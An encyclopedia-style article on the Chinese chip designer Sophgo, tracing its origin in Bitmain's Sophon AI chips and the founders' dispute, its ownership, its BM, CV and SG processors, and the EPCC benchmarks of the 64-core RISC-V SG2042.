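# Sophgo: how Bitmain's AI chip business became a separate company

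## Background: Bitmain's AI chips and the dispute between its founders, 2016–2021

Sophgo (算能) is a Chinese company that designs processors, most of them for running neural networks. It sells AI chips under the Sophon (算丰) brand, which it took over from the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain. Sophgo became widely known in October 2024, when the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC stopped supplying it after analysts found a piece of silicon in a Huawei AI processor that matched one of Sophgo's orders. Huawei is under US sanctions, and Sophgo denies having done business with it.

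The Sophon chips and the reliance on TSMC both began at Bitmain, which Micree Zhan (Zhan Ketuan) and Jihan Wu founded in Beijing in 2013. Zhan was an electronics engineer who had a television set-top box business. Wu, an investment analyst, had translated bitcoin's founding paper into Chinese. Zhan led chip development and Wu handled the market, according to Peddie's *Bitmain’s AI chips are real—and radioactive*.

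### From mining chips to neural networks

Bitmain is a fabless company, meaning it designs chips and pays another company, a foundry, to manufacture them. Its engineers design the circuit, turn it into a layout and send the layout to the foundry, a step called tape-out. Mistakes become expensive after tape-out. The foundry prints many copies of the design on a round silicon wafer, which is then cut into individual pieces called dies. A packaging firm seals one or more dies into a finished processor. BitMEX Research's *Unboxing Bitmain’s IPO* (2018), an analysis from the research arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, listed TSMC and Samsung among the foundries and described Bitmain as having "no presence or prospects" in that part of the industry.

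Bitmain's mining chips are application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are chips designed for one kind of task. Bitcoin miners run a number and a summary of recent transactions through a fixed formula, competing to find a number that gives an acceptable result. There is no known shortcut, so they try numbers as fast as they can. The formula has 64 steps, mostly integer addition, and bitcoin applies it twice, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why the Biggest Bitcoin Mines Are in China*. Since the calculation never changes, a designer can build it directly into the chip's circuitry and repeat the circuit as many times as will fit. However, the chip's owner cannot switch it to another algorithm, and an expert quoted by TechNode (2018) put the cost of developing an ASIC at $50 million to $100 million.

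Neural networks also require huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions, most of them independent of one another. Graphics chips, which have thousands of cores working in parallel, therefore suited both miners and AI researchers, as Electronic Design noted. A company that can pack small arithmetic units onto a chip, limit its power use, have TSMC manufacture it and sell it in finished machines already has much of what it needs to make AI chips. Jihan Wu made roughly this case in 2018, when he told reporters that AI "requires lots of computations", as quoted in Finance Magnates' *Bitmain is Planning to Conquer the AI Industry*.

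Peddie's claim that the architecture of a mining chip "maps directly" onto what small AI chips require seems too strong. A mining chip needs hardly any memory, because each attempt starts from fewer than a hundred bytes. A neural-network chip has to fetch millions of stored values, and moving them often takes longer than the arithmetic. The calculations also vary with the design of each customer's network, so the chip must be programmable, and its maker has to supply software that translates those networks into the chip's instructions. According to an article on the Taiwanese site BlockTempo, AI chips are harder to design than mining chips.

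### The Sophon chips

Bitmain began developing its Sophon line in early 2016, according to Tang Weiwei, then its director of product strategy. In an interview quoted by BlockTempo, Tang said the company started thinking about future markets in 2015 and chose AI as its next main target in 2016. In IEEE Spectrum's *Bitcoin's Biggest Tech Player to Release AI Chips and Computers*, a Bitmain employee put the start of development at the end of 2015. Peddie's date of 2017–2018 seems too late, since the first tape-out was in April 2017. Zhan chose the name. He told Quartz that it came to him during his nightly meditation, while he was reading Liu Cixin's science-fiction novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a sophon is a computer made from a single proton.

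Bitmain launched its first AI chip, the BM1680, in Beijing on 8 November 2017. It was for both training, in which a network learns from examples, and inference, in which the finished network processes new data. According to WikiChip Fuse's *Bitcoin giant Bitmain enters the AI market with the BM1680 neural processor* (2017), the chip had 64 processing units, each with its own small memory, and was made on TSMC's 28-nanometre process. (Smaller numbers denote newer processes, which fit more circuitry into the same area.) Together the units performed 2 trillion operations a second, or 2 teraflops, on 32-bit numbers. The chip typically drew 25 watts, and 41 at full load.

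The design was "systolic", meaning that data moved through the units in waves, with each unit passing its results to the next. This reduces trips to memory. Google had used the same idea in its own AI chip, which Bitmain's Janet Zhao described to IEEE Spectrum as "a cool role model". Google's chip did inference with 8-bit numbers, which need far less circuitry than 32-bit numbers, but training typically needs higher precision. Bitmain chose 32 bits, using more of the chip's area so that it could also train networks, a market where it would compete directly with Nvidia.

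Bitmain was far behind Nvidia in computing speed. BlockTempo compared its plans with Nvidia's V100, also from 2017, which reached 15 teraflops on 32-bit numbers and 120 in a mixed-precision mode meant for neural networks. Bitmain competed on price, selling the BM1680 on a $600 card, according to Bloomberg's *The World’s Dominant Crypto-Mining Company Wants to Own AI*. Wu said the company was pursuing work that Nvidia and its rival AMD "cannot take care of well enough". Bitmain also offered a server with four of the chips for video and image analysis.

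The BM1682 followed in March 2018 and was a modest advance. Like its predecessor, it was a 28-nanometre chip for both training and inference. WikiChip's *Sophon BM1682* lists its performance as 3 teraflops. Electronics-Lab reported that Bitmain later built a server around 18 of the chips.

Unlike Bitmain's earlier AI chips, the BM1880, launched on 17 October 2018, was an "edge" chip, made for cameras and other devices that process data on the spot instead of sending it to a data centre. It did inference only. WikiChip's *Sophon BM1880* lists its speed as 2 trillion 8-bit operations a second at 2.5 watts, though Peddie puts the basic speed at half that and attributes the rest to a mathematical shortcut that saves multiplications in image-recognition networks. The chip had two conventional ARM processor cores and a small core using RISC-V, an open instruction set that anyone may use without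 a licence fee. A development board cost $129. Peddie writes that the chip found "limited commercial deployment".

The next chip, the BM1684, did not arrive until 2019. Tang had promised mass production in the last quarter of 2018, on TSMC's 12-nanometre process, with 6 teraflops at 30 watts. In October 2018 TechNode still expected the chip by the end of the year (*矿机”起家比特大陆再发AI终端芯片 聚焦安防*, 2018). Peddie lists the finished product at 17.6 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which is not directly comparable with Tang's figure because teraflops count operations on longer numbers. The chip also had eight ARM cores and could decode 32 high-definition video streams at once, which suited the security-camera market Bitmain had been pursuing.

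### What Bitmain told investors

Bitmain's September 2018 application to list its shares in Hong Kong shows how small its AI business was. The Taipei Times reported that sales of mining hardware made up 94.3% of revenue in the first half of that year, and Katherine Wu's *Bitmain-sanity?* (2018) put the company's own mining at another 3.3%. The remaining 2.4% of the $2.845 billion total, about $68 million, came from AI chips, mining-pool fees, hosting and everything else, so AI revenue was less than that, possibly far less. Four months before the application, Jihan Wu had estimated that AI chips would bring in as much as 40% of revenue within five years.

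Bitmain's effort on AI chips was out of proportion to their sales. By June 2018 the company had 840 research and development staff, about 30% of its workforce, though they worked on mining as well as AI. Katherine Wu's article also repeats a rumour that Bitmain was paying a recruiting firm $1 million a month just to find AI-chip engineers.

The papers also documented Bitmain's dependence on TSMC, which they name 33 times, according to Culpan's *Bitmain’s Prospectus Reveals a Lot About Bitcoin’s Wild Ride* (2018). Materials and manufacturing, which Bitmain described as payments to its production partners, cost $1.5 billion in the first half of 2018, according to CoinDesk's *Bitmain By the Numbers* (2018). At the end of June, TSMC held $652.9 million in advance payments from Bitmain, nearly twice Bitmain's net cash, according to BitMEX Research's *Unboxing Bitmain’s IPO (Part 2)* (2018). AI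 chips could in time have made Bitmain less dependent on bitcoin, but not on TSMC, which manufactured them too.

Those advance payments became a burden when cryptocurrency prices fell. Bitmain admitted in the prospectus that it had ordered heavily in early 2018, expecting growth that did not come. BitMEX Research calculated a second-quarter loss of $395 million by subtracting leaked first-quarter figures from the half-year accounts. The listing application lapsed in March 2019, ending the prospect of new money for either business (The Star, *Crypto mining giant Bitmain lets Hong Kong IPO application lapse*, 2019).

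### The founders' dispute

Zhan and Wu seem to have fallen out over how much to spend, and on what, once money was short. This seems more likely than the usual account, in which Zhan wanted AI and Wu wanted cryptocurrency. Caixin's *Cryptomining Giant's Choice of New AI Head Signals Strategy Shift* (2020) said that Zhan had been pushing to make AI chips a cornerstone of the company alongside mining machines, and that Wu "reportedly disagreed". But in July 2017 Wu had told IEEE Spectrum that Bitmain could not rely solely on bitcoin's success, and he was also the one who made the 40% forecast.

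Wu had put large sums into Bitcoin Cash, a 2017 offshoot of bitcoin, and said he had lost $800 million on it, according to Wang Hailu's 2020 feature *The Rise and Fall of Bitmain* in the Chinese outlet LatePost. Wu also said that Zhan's AI investments had cost the company $1.5 billion in 2017 and 2018, through four failed tape-outs of chips at 16, 12 and 10 nanometres.

The second figure, Wu's $1.5 billion, is not a usable estimate of what the Sophon chips cost. An employee in the chip department told LatePost that Wu had exaggerated the losses several times over, and that a failed tape-out does not in itself cause a loss on that scale. Before the dispute became public, BitMEX Research had reported failed Bitmain chips at exactly those three sizes, but called them bitcoin-mining chips. It put the related write-downs at $493 million over the 18 months to June 2018. Bitmain blamed the write-downs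 on falling cryptocurrency prices, so even that total is not purely the cost of failed designs. Later losses may have added to it.

In December 2018 Zhan gathered more than 30 core employees and proposed that he and Wu stop serving as joint chief executives. After a night of negotiation both stepped down. Zhan stayed on as chairman and Wu as a director, and a manager from the mining-machine business took over. Bitmain then made deep job cuts, which Wu had wanted and Zhan had resisted. Zhan paid separately for the team working on AI devices. By mid-2019 he had rejoined technical discussions at Bitmain and begun to reorganise the company. One employee thought Wu came back because Zhan planned to replace the finance chief, an old classmate of Wu's.

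Zhan held 36% of Bitmain's shares and Wu held 20.25%. Because the founders' shares carried ten votes each, Zhan had 59.6% of the votes, which made him secure on paper. But Wu was executive director of the Hong Kong company through which Bitmain's Cayman Islands parent owned the Beijing business. In late October 2019 he used that position to replace Zhan as the Beijing company's legal representative, the person who can bind it by signature. He then emailed all staff that Zhan no longer held any post. Two weeks later, shareholders abolished the ten-vote shares at a meeting Zhan did not attend. Zhan's side said he never received notice of the meeting; Wu had sent the notices by sea mail to an agent in the Cayman Islands. LatePost got much of this account from Zhan's lawyer and from employees under pseudonyms, but checked the facts with both sides.

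Wu's camp said that he had come back to fix a cash crisis. He did not close the AI department. Around the new year Bitmain made Wang Jun its chief executive, a new title. Wang was 33, had worked at Google and Baidu, and had run Bitmain's software research. He told Caixin that the AI business would continue but would inevitably "scale back", and would concentrate on products it could sell in volume instead of a scattered range. Its customers at the time included Baidu and the city government of Fuzhou. More than 300 of Bitmain's 1,500 employees worked in AI, and Caixin learned that the company planned to lay off about half of them before the Lunar New Year in late January 2020. In July 2020, LatePost reported that nearly two-thirds of the AI team had gone. The figures may differ because Caixin described a plan and LatePost its result, or because the two outlets counted different groups. Zhan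 called the layoffs "an almost suicidal wrong decision" in an open letter.

Zhan challenged his removal with a lawsuit in the Cayman Islands over his voting rights and with complaints in Beijing about the change of legal representative. The complaints brought results sooner, with the government of Haidian, the Beijing district where Bitmain was registered, finding for him in January 2020 and again in April. In June he got back into the headquarters with the help of a locksmith. The company then had two managements. The AI and chip teams gradually returned to work under Zhan, while sales, finance, IT and the mining-machine developers stayed with Wu.

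Wu and Zhan settled in January 2021. Wu announced the terms in an encrypted letter, which The Block's *Jihan Wu writes in coded letter that he's officially stepping down* (2021) decoded. Zhan paid $600 million for almost half of the shares held by Wu and a group of other founding shareholders. Bitmain lent him $400 million of it, and he agreed to raise the rest outside the company. The Block calculated that the price valued Bitmain at about $4 billion, down from $14.5 billion in the summer of 2018. Wu resigned as chairman and chief executive and left with Bitdeer, the cloud-mining business. The terms The Block reported did not cover the Sophon chips, but Zhan, their chief backer, now ran Bitmain without Wu.

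## How Sophgo was founded, and who owns and runs it

Zhan took charge of Bitmain in January 2021. Later that year the AI business moved from Bitmain to Sophgo, a company he had founded in 2019. Some reports treat Sophgo's founding and the move as one event, which helps explain why they disagree about when Sophgo began.

### The founding and the transfer of the Sophon business

According to the history on its website, Sophgo was established in 2019. Asia Times gives the date as April 2019 and names Zhan as the founder. The Information, a US technology news site, also reported that Zhan founded the company in 2019, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitmain, Co-Founder Deny Involvement in Reported US Probe on Huawei* (2024).

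Two other reports give 2020. Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*, on the trade site eeNews Europe, says Sophgo began that year as a spin-off from Bitmain. Sun's (2024) *Sophgo Responds to U.S. Chip Export Restrictions, Denies Business Ties with Huawei*, on the Chinese business site TMTPost, describes Sophgo as Bitmain's Sophon division, renamed in 2020 after the founders fell out. Irene Gao, Bitmain's president of mining, gave a still later date, telling The Wire China in mid-2025 that Bitmain had spun off its AI business in 2021.

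The 2019 and 2021 dates are consistent, because Zhan set up a legal entity in 2019 and the Sophon business moved into it in 2021. Sophgo lists Sophon's merger into the company under 2021, the same year Gao gave for the spin-off. This agreement is some evidence that the year is right, since the two companies had different reasons to mention the event. Sophgo presents Sophon as its flagship brand, and Bitmain wants to show that it has left AI.

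The history of the BM1684 chip also suggests a later transfer. TheEnergyMag reported that Zhan was presenting it as Bitmain's "third-generation AI chip" at a conference in Shenzhen in October 2019 when Wu removed him. Sophon chips were therefore still Bitmain products six months after Sophgo's founding. In January 2020 Bitmain's new chief executive was still planning the future of the AI department.

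The evidence supports 2019 better than 2020 as Sophgo's founding year. The founders were still fighting over Bitmain in 2020, and the only event Sophgo lists for that year is the release of the CV183 chip series. TMTPost was also inconsistent. According to Asia Times, another of its articles, published the same day as Sun's, said Sophgo was established in 2019. Sophgo may have started hiring or trading in 2020, but neither Clarke nor Sun mentions this. The month is less certain than the year, because Asia Times gives no source for April.

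If Zhan founded Sophgo in April, he did so six months before he was removed from Bitmain, so his removal was not the reason. He was still Bitmain's chairman and was paying separately for its team working on AI devices. He could have meant Sophgo to house that team, which would explain why he wanted a second chip company, but no account of the founding makes this connection.

### Cvitek and the funding rounds

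Sophgo also absorbed a second chip designer, Cvitek. According to Asia Times, Zhao Hong'ai, now Sophgo's chief executive, founded Sophon in 2016 and Cvitek in 2019, and the two Beijing firms later merged into Sophgo.

The Sophon chips were a Bitmain project from the outset, so Zhao cannot have started them independently. In *Unveiling Sophgo*, a commentary for the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, Li names Zhan as the founder of a firm called Sophon Technologies. The two accounts would be compatible if Zhao had set up or headed a Bitmain subsidiary of that name. Neither article cites a company registration that would show whether he did.

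Sophgo's CV chips appear to come from Cvitek. The initials match, and the first CV series came out in 2020, the year after Cvitek was founded. Li distinguishes these chips, which use RISC-V, from the BM series that Sophgo took over from Bitmain. The date of the Cvitek merger is unclear because Sophgo leaves Cvitek out of its own history. That history includes the CV183, but it also includes chips that Bitmain released in 2017 and 2018, before Sophgo existed, so the CV183 entry doesn't show that Cvitek had joined by 2020.

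Sophgo completed an A round of financing in 2021 and an A+ round in 2022. An A round is usually a young company's first large sale of shares to venture investors, and an A+ round is a follow-up before the next full round. Sophgo does not name the investors or give the amounts for either round. The A round took place in the same year as the Sophon merger, so the investors may have been paying mainly for the business that came from Bitmain. Issuing new shares normally reduces existing shareholders' percentages, so Zhan probably owned a larger share of Sophgo before 2021 than he does now.

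### The people in charge

Zhan is Sophgo's chairman, Zhao its chief executive and Chen Weiyu its president, according to a list that Asia Times published in October 2024. Zhao, who is also the legal representative, has a master's degree from Peking University's School of Integrated Circuits and ten years' experience in product planning, research management, sales and marketing. The list predates the US sanctions on Sophgo, and other people may hold these posts now.

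The company's full name, Xiamen Sophgo Technologies, includes the name of a port city in south-eastern China, but its contact address is in Haidian, the Beijing district where Bitmain was registered. Sophgo says it has research centres in more than ten Chinese cities and that over 70% of its staff work in research and development.

Zhao may not have been the first legal representative. According to TMTPost, Zhan hired a former Huawei employee, Li Qi, as legal representative and director when he established Sophgo in 2019, and Li Qi left in 2021. Li Qi would be a personal link between Sophgo and Huawei. Asia Times, which relayed the claim, reported that the TMTPost article disappeared from the Chinese internet on the afternoon of 28 October 2024, the day it came out, although copies still circulated abroad.

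The claim has no visible support beyond that article. TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) also reported that Sophgo had employed former Huawei staff in such posts at its launch, but it lists TMTPost among its sources and cites no registry entry for Li Qi. China's company register records changes of legal representative, so an extract could confirm the appointment and its dates, though not Li Qi's earlier employer. The article's removal is not evidence that it was wrong, because Bitmain and Sophgo had both just threatened to sue over what they called false reports, and Asia Times gives no reason for the removal.

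Even if the report is accurate, it is weak evidence of dealings between Sophgo and Huawei. Huawei is one of China's largest technology employers, and a manager from there would have been an obvious hire for Zhan, who had tried to reproduce its methods at Bitmain. A 2020 article on the Chinese site Odaily, cited by Asia Times, described his "Huawei dream" of 2018 and 2019, when he insisted that Bitmain copy Huawei's systems for product development and personnel. Wu ended the experiment in 2020. TMTPost also reported a 2018 partnership in which a Bitmain unit provided bitcoin wallets for Huawei phone users, but that did not involve making chips.

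### Who owns the shares

Zhan ultimately owns between 22% and 23% of Sophgo. He holds this stake through Beihaishan Beside Investment Partnership, an investment vehicle he fully owns, according to a December 2024 Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Xiamen Qiayi Technology, which is controlled by Sophgo's senior executives under Zhao's lead, owns a larger stake.

| Holder | Stake | Date | Origin of the figure |
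|---|---|---|---|
| Micree Zhan | about 22% | October 2024 | Chinese registration database, cited by The Information and relayed by TheEnergyMag |
| Micree Zhan | 22% | October 2024 | Tianyancha, a Chinese company search site, cited by Asia Times |
| Micree Zhan | 23% | December 2024 | WireScreen, a business-intelligence platform, and corporate records, cited by Reuters in The Standard |
| Micree Zhan | 22.6% | mid-2025 | WireScreen, cited by The Wire China |
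| Xiamen Qiayi Technology | 33.1% | October 2024 | Tianyancha, cited by Asia Times |
| Zhao Hong'ai | around 30% | October 2024 | Public records, cited by TMTPost and relayed by TrendForce |

The figures for Zhan agree apart from rounding, but they are probably not independent, since such services compile the same official company filings. Those filings list the registered shareholders and would not show a private agreement about how to vote the shares.

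If Zhao personally owned around 30% of Sophgo, her stake would be larger than Zhan's, but The Wire China reports that Zhan has the largest stake of any individual. TMTPost probably counted most or all of Qiayi's holding as hers. Zhao could control Qiayi while owning only part of it, and other executives seem to have shares in it.

By these figures, no single shareholder has a majority. Zhan and Qiayi hold about 55% between them, enough to outvote everyone else if they act together. The remaining 45% or so belongs to holders not named in these reports, presumably including the investors from the two funding rounds.

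### Is Bitmain the parent company?

TrendForce describes Bitmain as Sophgo's "parent company". A parent controls another company, normally by owning more than half of its shares, but TrendForce cites no Bitmain shareholding, and the ownership figures do not show one either. Reuters uses the looser word "affiliate", and Li calls Sophgo "affiliated with" Bitmain.

Zhan is a major shareholder of both companies. He can influence both, and they may cooperate closely because of him, but his stakes don't entitle either company to share in the other's profits or appoint its managers. Calling Bitmain the parent would require evidence that it, or a company it controls, owns Sophgo shares. Those shares could in principle be part of the 45% whose owners are unnamed. The terms of the 2021 spin-off might rule this out, but neither Sophgo's history nor Gao's statement mentions what Bitmain received for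 its AI business, including whether it received shares. Zhan had interests on both sides of that transfer because he headed Bitmain and founded Sophgo.

Bitmain denies any such holding. Gao told The Wire China that there is "no equity relationship or business overlap" between the companies. The known shareholdings are consistent with her denial of an equity relationship, since Zhan's large stakes in both companies would not give either company a stake in the other.

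Gao also said that Bitmain is "not aware of, nor involved in" Zhan's other investments. This is hard to accept, because Sophgo took over Bitmain's own AI business while Zhan was running Bitmain. Bitmain also spoke on Zhan's behalf in October 2024, when it told TheEnergyMag that he had no connection with the reported investigation into Huawei's chip supply.

It is less clear whether the businesses overlap. Bitmain says it has concentrated on bitcoin mining since 2021, while Sophgo sells AI and RISC-V processors. But Reuters, in a report carried by The Standard, reviewed Chinese tenders in late 2024 and found that state-run universities and police stations had bought "Sophgo and Bitmain AI chips" over the previous two years. Some purchases therefore carried Bitmain's name after the spin-off. The report does not explain why, but the chips could have been old stock, or the tenders could still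 have used the earlier maker's name.

### Other links between the companies

Sophgo was still using a Bitmain email address in 2023 to communicate with the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, according to the same Reuters report. The Information also found that some Sophgo subsidiaries shared domain registries and email contacts with Bitmain, as TheEnergyMag relayed. The use of a Bitmain address with the regulator suggests that the companies had not fully separated their administration two years after the spin-off. An employee who moved to Sophgo in 2021 might have kept an old account, though it would be strange to use one with a foreign regulator. The shared address is little evidence of who owned Sophgo's shares.

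In mid-2025 the companies were also leasing offices on adjacent floors of a building in Haidian. The Wire China reported Gao's reply that the building is open to the public and has many independent tenants. Her explanation is plausible, and a business that has just left its former owner may well stay nearby. The offices would matter more if the companies also shared staff.

Bitmain and Sophgo shared at least one senior figure for several years. Zhou Feng, a top Bitmain executive and Zhan's brother-in-law, held supervisory roles at Sophgo subsidiaries. Gao described Zhou's role as advisory and said Zhou took no part in day-to-day work. If Zhou was a registered supervisor, his role was more than advisory, because Chinese company law gives supervisors the power to inspect a company's finances and oversee its directors. But supervisors don't manage the company, so Gao could be right about the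 day-to-day work.

Corporate records cited by The Wire China show that Zhou left these roles in January and February 2025. The magazine had reported on the roles in autumn 2024, and the US government put Sophgo on its trade blacklist in January. The timing suggests that Zhou left because the connection had become a liability while Bitmain was planning a headquarters and factory in the United States. Neither company has given that as the reason.

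Asia Times also reports that Taiwan fined two Bitmain units, IC Link and WiseCore Technology, in March 2021 for recruiting local chip engineers to work in mainland China without government approval. Richard Hu Weixing, a dean at the University of Macau, wrote in 2024 that some mainland firms had used these units to access the manufacturing services of TSMC and the Taiwanese packaging company ASE. Asia Times does not report that Sophgo was one of those firms, so this does not strengthen the link between Bitmain and Sophgo.

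Zhan still held a stake after Zhou left. The Wire China's figure of 22.6% is from mid-2025, several months after Zhou's departure, and is the most recent in the table. Peddie later repeated a figure of about 22% without citing newer records. Zhan may have bought or sold shares since mid-2025.

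## Sophgo's processors: AI chips and the SG2042 server chip

Sophgo's processors fall into three families, with names beginning BM, CV and SG. The BM chips are the successors to Bitmain's AI processors and go into servers and video-analysis boxes. The CV chips are smaller and go into cameras and similar devices. Most SG chips are RISC-V processors. The best known, the SG2042, came out in 2023 and was the first mass-produced 64-core RISC-V processor.

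A chip's prefix doesn't always indicate what is inside. Sophgo's product catalogue also describes the CV180x and CV181x series as RISC-V chips, and the SG2000 is closer to a CV chip than to the SG2042. Apache NuttX's *SOPHGO SG2000* lists two small RISC-V cores, an Arm core and a TPU (Sophgo's name for its neural-network circuitry) that performs 0.5 trillion 8-bit operations a second. A board maker quoted in *Sophgo Blends a Proprietary TPU with RISC-V and Arm Cores* says the SG2000's uses include surveillance cameras and facial-recognition attendance machines.

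The SG2300x seems to be a BM chip under another name. Peddie identifies it as the BM1688, but the figures Halfacree gives in *Radxa's AICore SG2300x Module Brings 32 TOPS to Bear on Edge AI* match the faster BM1684X.

### The BM processors

The BM1684X came out in 2022. It runs 8-bit calculations almost twice as fast as the Bitmain-era BM1684, on the same 12-nanometre process. It also handles 16-bit numbers, which suit networks that lose accuracy when reduced to 8 bits. The BM1688, released in 2023, is smaller and has slower processor cores, but it added a 4-bit mode.

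| Chip | 4-bit | 8-bit | 16-bit | 32-bit | Memory | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM1684X | – | 32 | 16 | 2 | 16 GB | Peddie; CNX Software |
| BM1688 | 32 | 16 | 4 | 0.5 | 8 GB on Banana Pi's module | Peddie; Banana Pi |

The speeds are theoretical maximums in trillions of operations a second, and the 16-bit and 32-bit columns refer to floating-point numbers. The BM1684X speeds come from CNX Software's *SOPHON BM1684/BM1684X Edge AI computer delivers up to 32 TOPS* (2023). They agree with Sophgo's *AI Accelerator Card SC7 HP75*, which describes a card with exactly three times the rated speed in each format and three times as many Arm cores, presumably because it carries three of the chips. The same page still calls Sophgo's programming toolkit the "BITMAIN Neural Network SDK".

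Both chips are mainly for inference on video. One BM1684X can analyse 32 high-definition streams at once, and Sophgo's catalogue includes a server that handles 416, which would take 13 chips. Others have used it outside security. *CFIS-YOLO* (2025) ran a network on a BM1684X to find defects in wood, and lists its power consumption as 20 watts. (The paper wrongly attributes the chip's TPU to Google.)

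The BM1688 handles 16 streams. Banana Pi's *BananaPi BPI SM9* suggests it for industrial computers, drones and professional cameras, and advertises the company's module as compatible with Nvidia's Orin Nano and NX series. A customer could therefore replace an Nvidia module without redesigning the whole device, but would still need to convert the software.

The BM1690, released in 2024, is for a different market. Sophgo describes it as a processor for both training and running large models, but its company history gives no speeds, memory size or process node. The catalogue lists only the BM1684X and BM1688 as TPU processors. It also includes a server, and Sophgo says a single card in it can run a language model with 70 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, a model that size would be far too large for the video chips' memory. Çıtak (2025) reported that another Sophgo card, the SC11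 FP300, had passed tests at China Telecommunication Technology Labs running DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. The announcement came from Sophgo, and the phrase "stable and effective" does not indicate how fast the card was. The server's card and the SC11 FP300 may both use the BM1690.

### Measuring the chips against Huawei's

US export rules measure a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP). This is the chip's maximum speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, using the number format that gives the highest result. Multiplying by length keeps a chip from scoring higher just because it works on shorter numbers. The main licensing threshold is a TPP of 4,800, with lower thresholds for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area.

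The BM1688 has a TPP of 128, which it reaches in both 8-bit mode (16 × 8) and 4-bit mode (32 × 4). Its 16-bit and 32-bit modes give 64 and 16. The BM1684X has a TPP of 256, which it reaches at both 8 and 16 bits.

Huawei's Ascend 910B scores above 5,000. EvoKernel's *Ascend 910B*, a page in an online hardware database, lists 320 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 320 × 16 = 5,120. That is 40 times the BM1688's score and 20 times the BM1684X's. EvoKernel repeats manufacturers' claims, which makes it a weak source, but TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlunxin P800 AI Accelerator Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2026) calls a Baidu chip with a 16-bit speed of 345 trillion operations a second comparable to the 910B. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that the 910B comes in several models, so no single score fits them all, but an error of 10% or 20% would hardly matter given the size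 of the gap.

Neither video chip appears to have supplied the 910B's computing power, since even the card rated at three times the BM1684X would score only 768. If the die that matched a Sophgo order did the Huawei processor's main calculations, it was much larger than a BM1684X or BM1688.

It could in principle have been related to the BM1690, but no speed has been published for that chip, so its TPP can't be calculated. To reach 4,800, the BM1690 would need a 16-bit speed of 300 trillion operations a second, almost 19 times that of the BM1684X. That would be a big jump for Sophgo, though not an implausible one for a chip meant to train large models.

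A catalogue also doesn't show what a company orders from its foundry, since a fabless company can have a chip made for one client and never advertise it. Sophgo says it wants to become the world's leading provider of "customized computing power", which could include such work or could just mean servers assembled to order. The low scores of its catalogue chips are therefore not evidence against a large custom order.

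### Who bought them

Much of what is known about Sophgo's customers comes from public tenders. According to the Reuters review in The Standard's *US plans to blacklist company that ordered TSMC chip*, Sophgo supplied local governments and state-owned firms, including China Telecom. The tenders also included universities that were building AI tools and police stations that wanted to improve their surveillance. Some of the chips they bought carried Bitmain's name, so it is unclear how many were Sophgo's own products. Tenders also provide little information about private customers.

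The US government made a similar claim about the police in January 2025. In the rule that added Sophgo to its trade blacklist, published on govinfo, it said that the listed companies "supply Chinese public security end users". Sophgo advertises to this market in its catalogue, which has a "Smart Public Security" section offering gait recognition, which identifies people by how they walk, and tools for analysing large volumes of video for law enforcement. The catalogue also covers more ordinary uses, such as checking hygiene in restaurant kitchens, monitoring petrol stations and catching people who throw things from high-rise buildings.

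Other firms, including Firefly, Radxa and Banana Pi, build Sophgo chips into their own boards and computers. Sales through these firms would make the chips' final users harder to trace.

### RISC-V and the SG2042

An instruction set is the set of commands that a processor can carry out, such as "add these two numbers" or "fetch this value from memory". Software compiled for one instruction set will not run directly on another. Intel and AMD use x86, which few other companies have the right to use, and Arm charges companies to use its instruction set. RISC-V is free to use and has a small base of commands with a range of optional extensions.

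The instruction set is free to use, but someone still has to design circuits that carry out its commands quickly. For the SG2042, Sophgo licensed the XuanTie C920 core from T-Head, Alibaba's chip division, and combined 64 of these cores with caches, memory controllers and connections to other hardware. For a later chip, the 16-core SG2380, it chose cores from the US firm SiFive, according to CNX Software's *Sophgo SG2380*. The release history on Sophgo's website runs to 2025 and does not include the SG2380.

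The SG2042's cores run at 2 GHz and are grouped into 16 clusters of four. Each core has a 64 KB cache for instructions and another 64 KB cache for data. Each cluster shares a 1 MB cache, and all 64 cores share a further 64 MB. Data that does not fit in these caches comes from main memory through four channels. Sophgo's *SG2042 Draft Spec V1.0* gives a maximum of 256 GB of memory and a speed of 1 trillion 64-bit operations a second.

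The cores also have vector instructions, which apply one command to several numbers at once. The vectors are 128 bits wide, enough for four 32-bit numbers or two 64-bit ones. The C920 followed version 0.7.1 of the RISC-V vector extension, a draft that is incompatible with the final version 1.0. The standard compilers, which turn source code into instructions, supported only the final version, so programmers who wanted to use the vectors needed T-Head's modified copy of an old compiler.

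The chip was still a big step for RISC-V. Manufacturers had produced more than 10 billion RISC-V cores by 2023, mostly for embedded uses such as microcontrollers. Researchers who wanted to try scientific software on RISC-V generally had to use single-board computers with a few slow cores, or emulate a processor on reprogrammable hardware, which was even slower. The SG2042 gave them 64 faster cores in a workstation they could buy, the Milk-V Pioneer.

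### The Edinburgh tests, 2023–2025

The University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, EPCC, tested the chip soon after its release. In *Is RISC-V ready for HPC prime-time* (HPC is high-performance computing), Brown, Lee and colleagues (2023) used RAJAPerf, a set of 64 short calculations typical of scientific programs, sorted into six groups. They first compared a single SG2042 core with one from the VisionFive V2, a four-core board that had been the best widely available RISC-V option. On average within each group, the SG2042 core was 5.6 to 11.8 times as fast with 32-bit numbers and 4.3 to 6.5 times as fast with 64-bit numbers.

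The paper's summary rounds the first range to "between five and ten times". That range is the more favorable of the two because both use the board's 64-bit speed as the baseline. The distortion is probably small, since the board gained little from switching to 32 bits. But scientific programs often need 64-bit numbers, so the lower range is a better guide for them.

The SG2042 did badly against x86 server chips. With all cores available, AMD's 64-core EPYC 7742 outperformed it by a factor of eight at 32 bits and five at 64 bits. An Intel chip with only 28 cores outperformed it by a factor of six at 32 bits and eight at 64 bits, and an older Intel chip with 18 cores did so by a factor of six at 32 bits and four at 64 bits. The SG2042 did outperform a four-core Intel chip from 2012.

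Some of the results suggested a problem with memory. On the group of calculations that mostly move data, 32 threads ran about 15 times as fast as one when the team spread them carefully across the chip. With 64 threads, the speedup fell to 1.5 times, so using the second half of the processor made these calculations slower.

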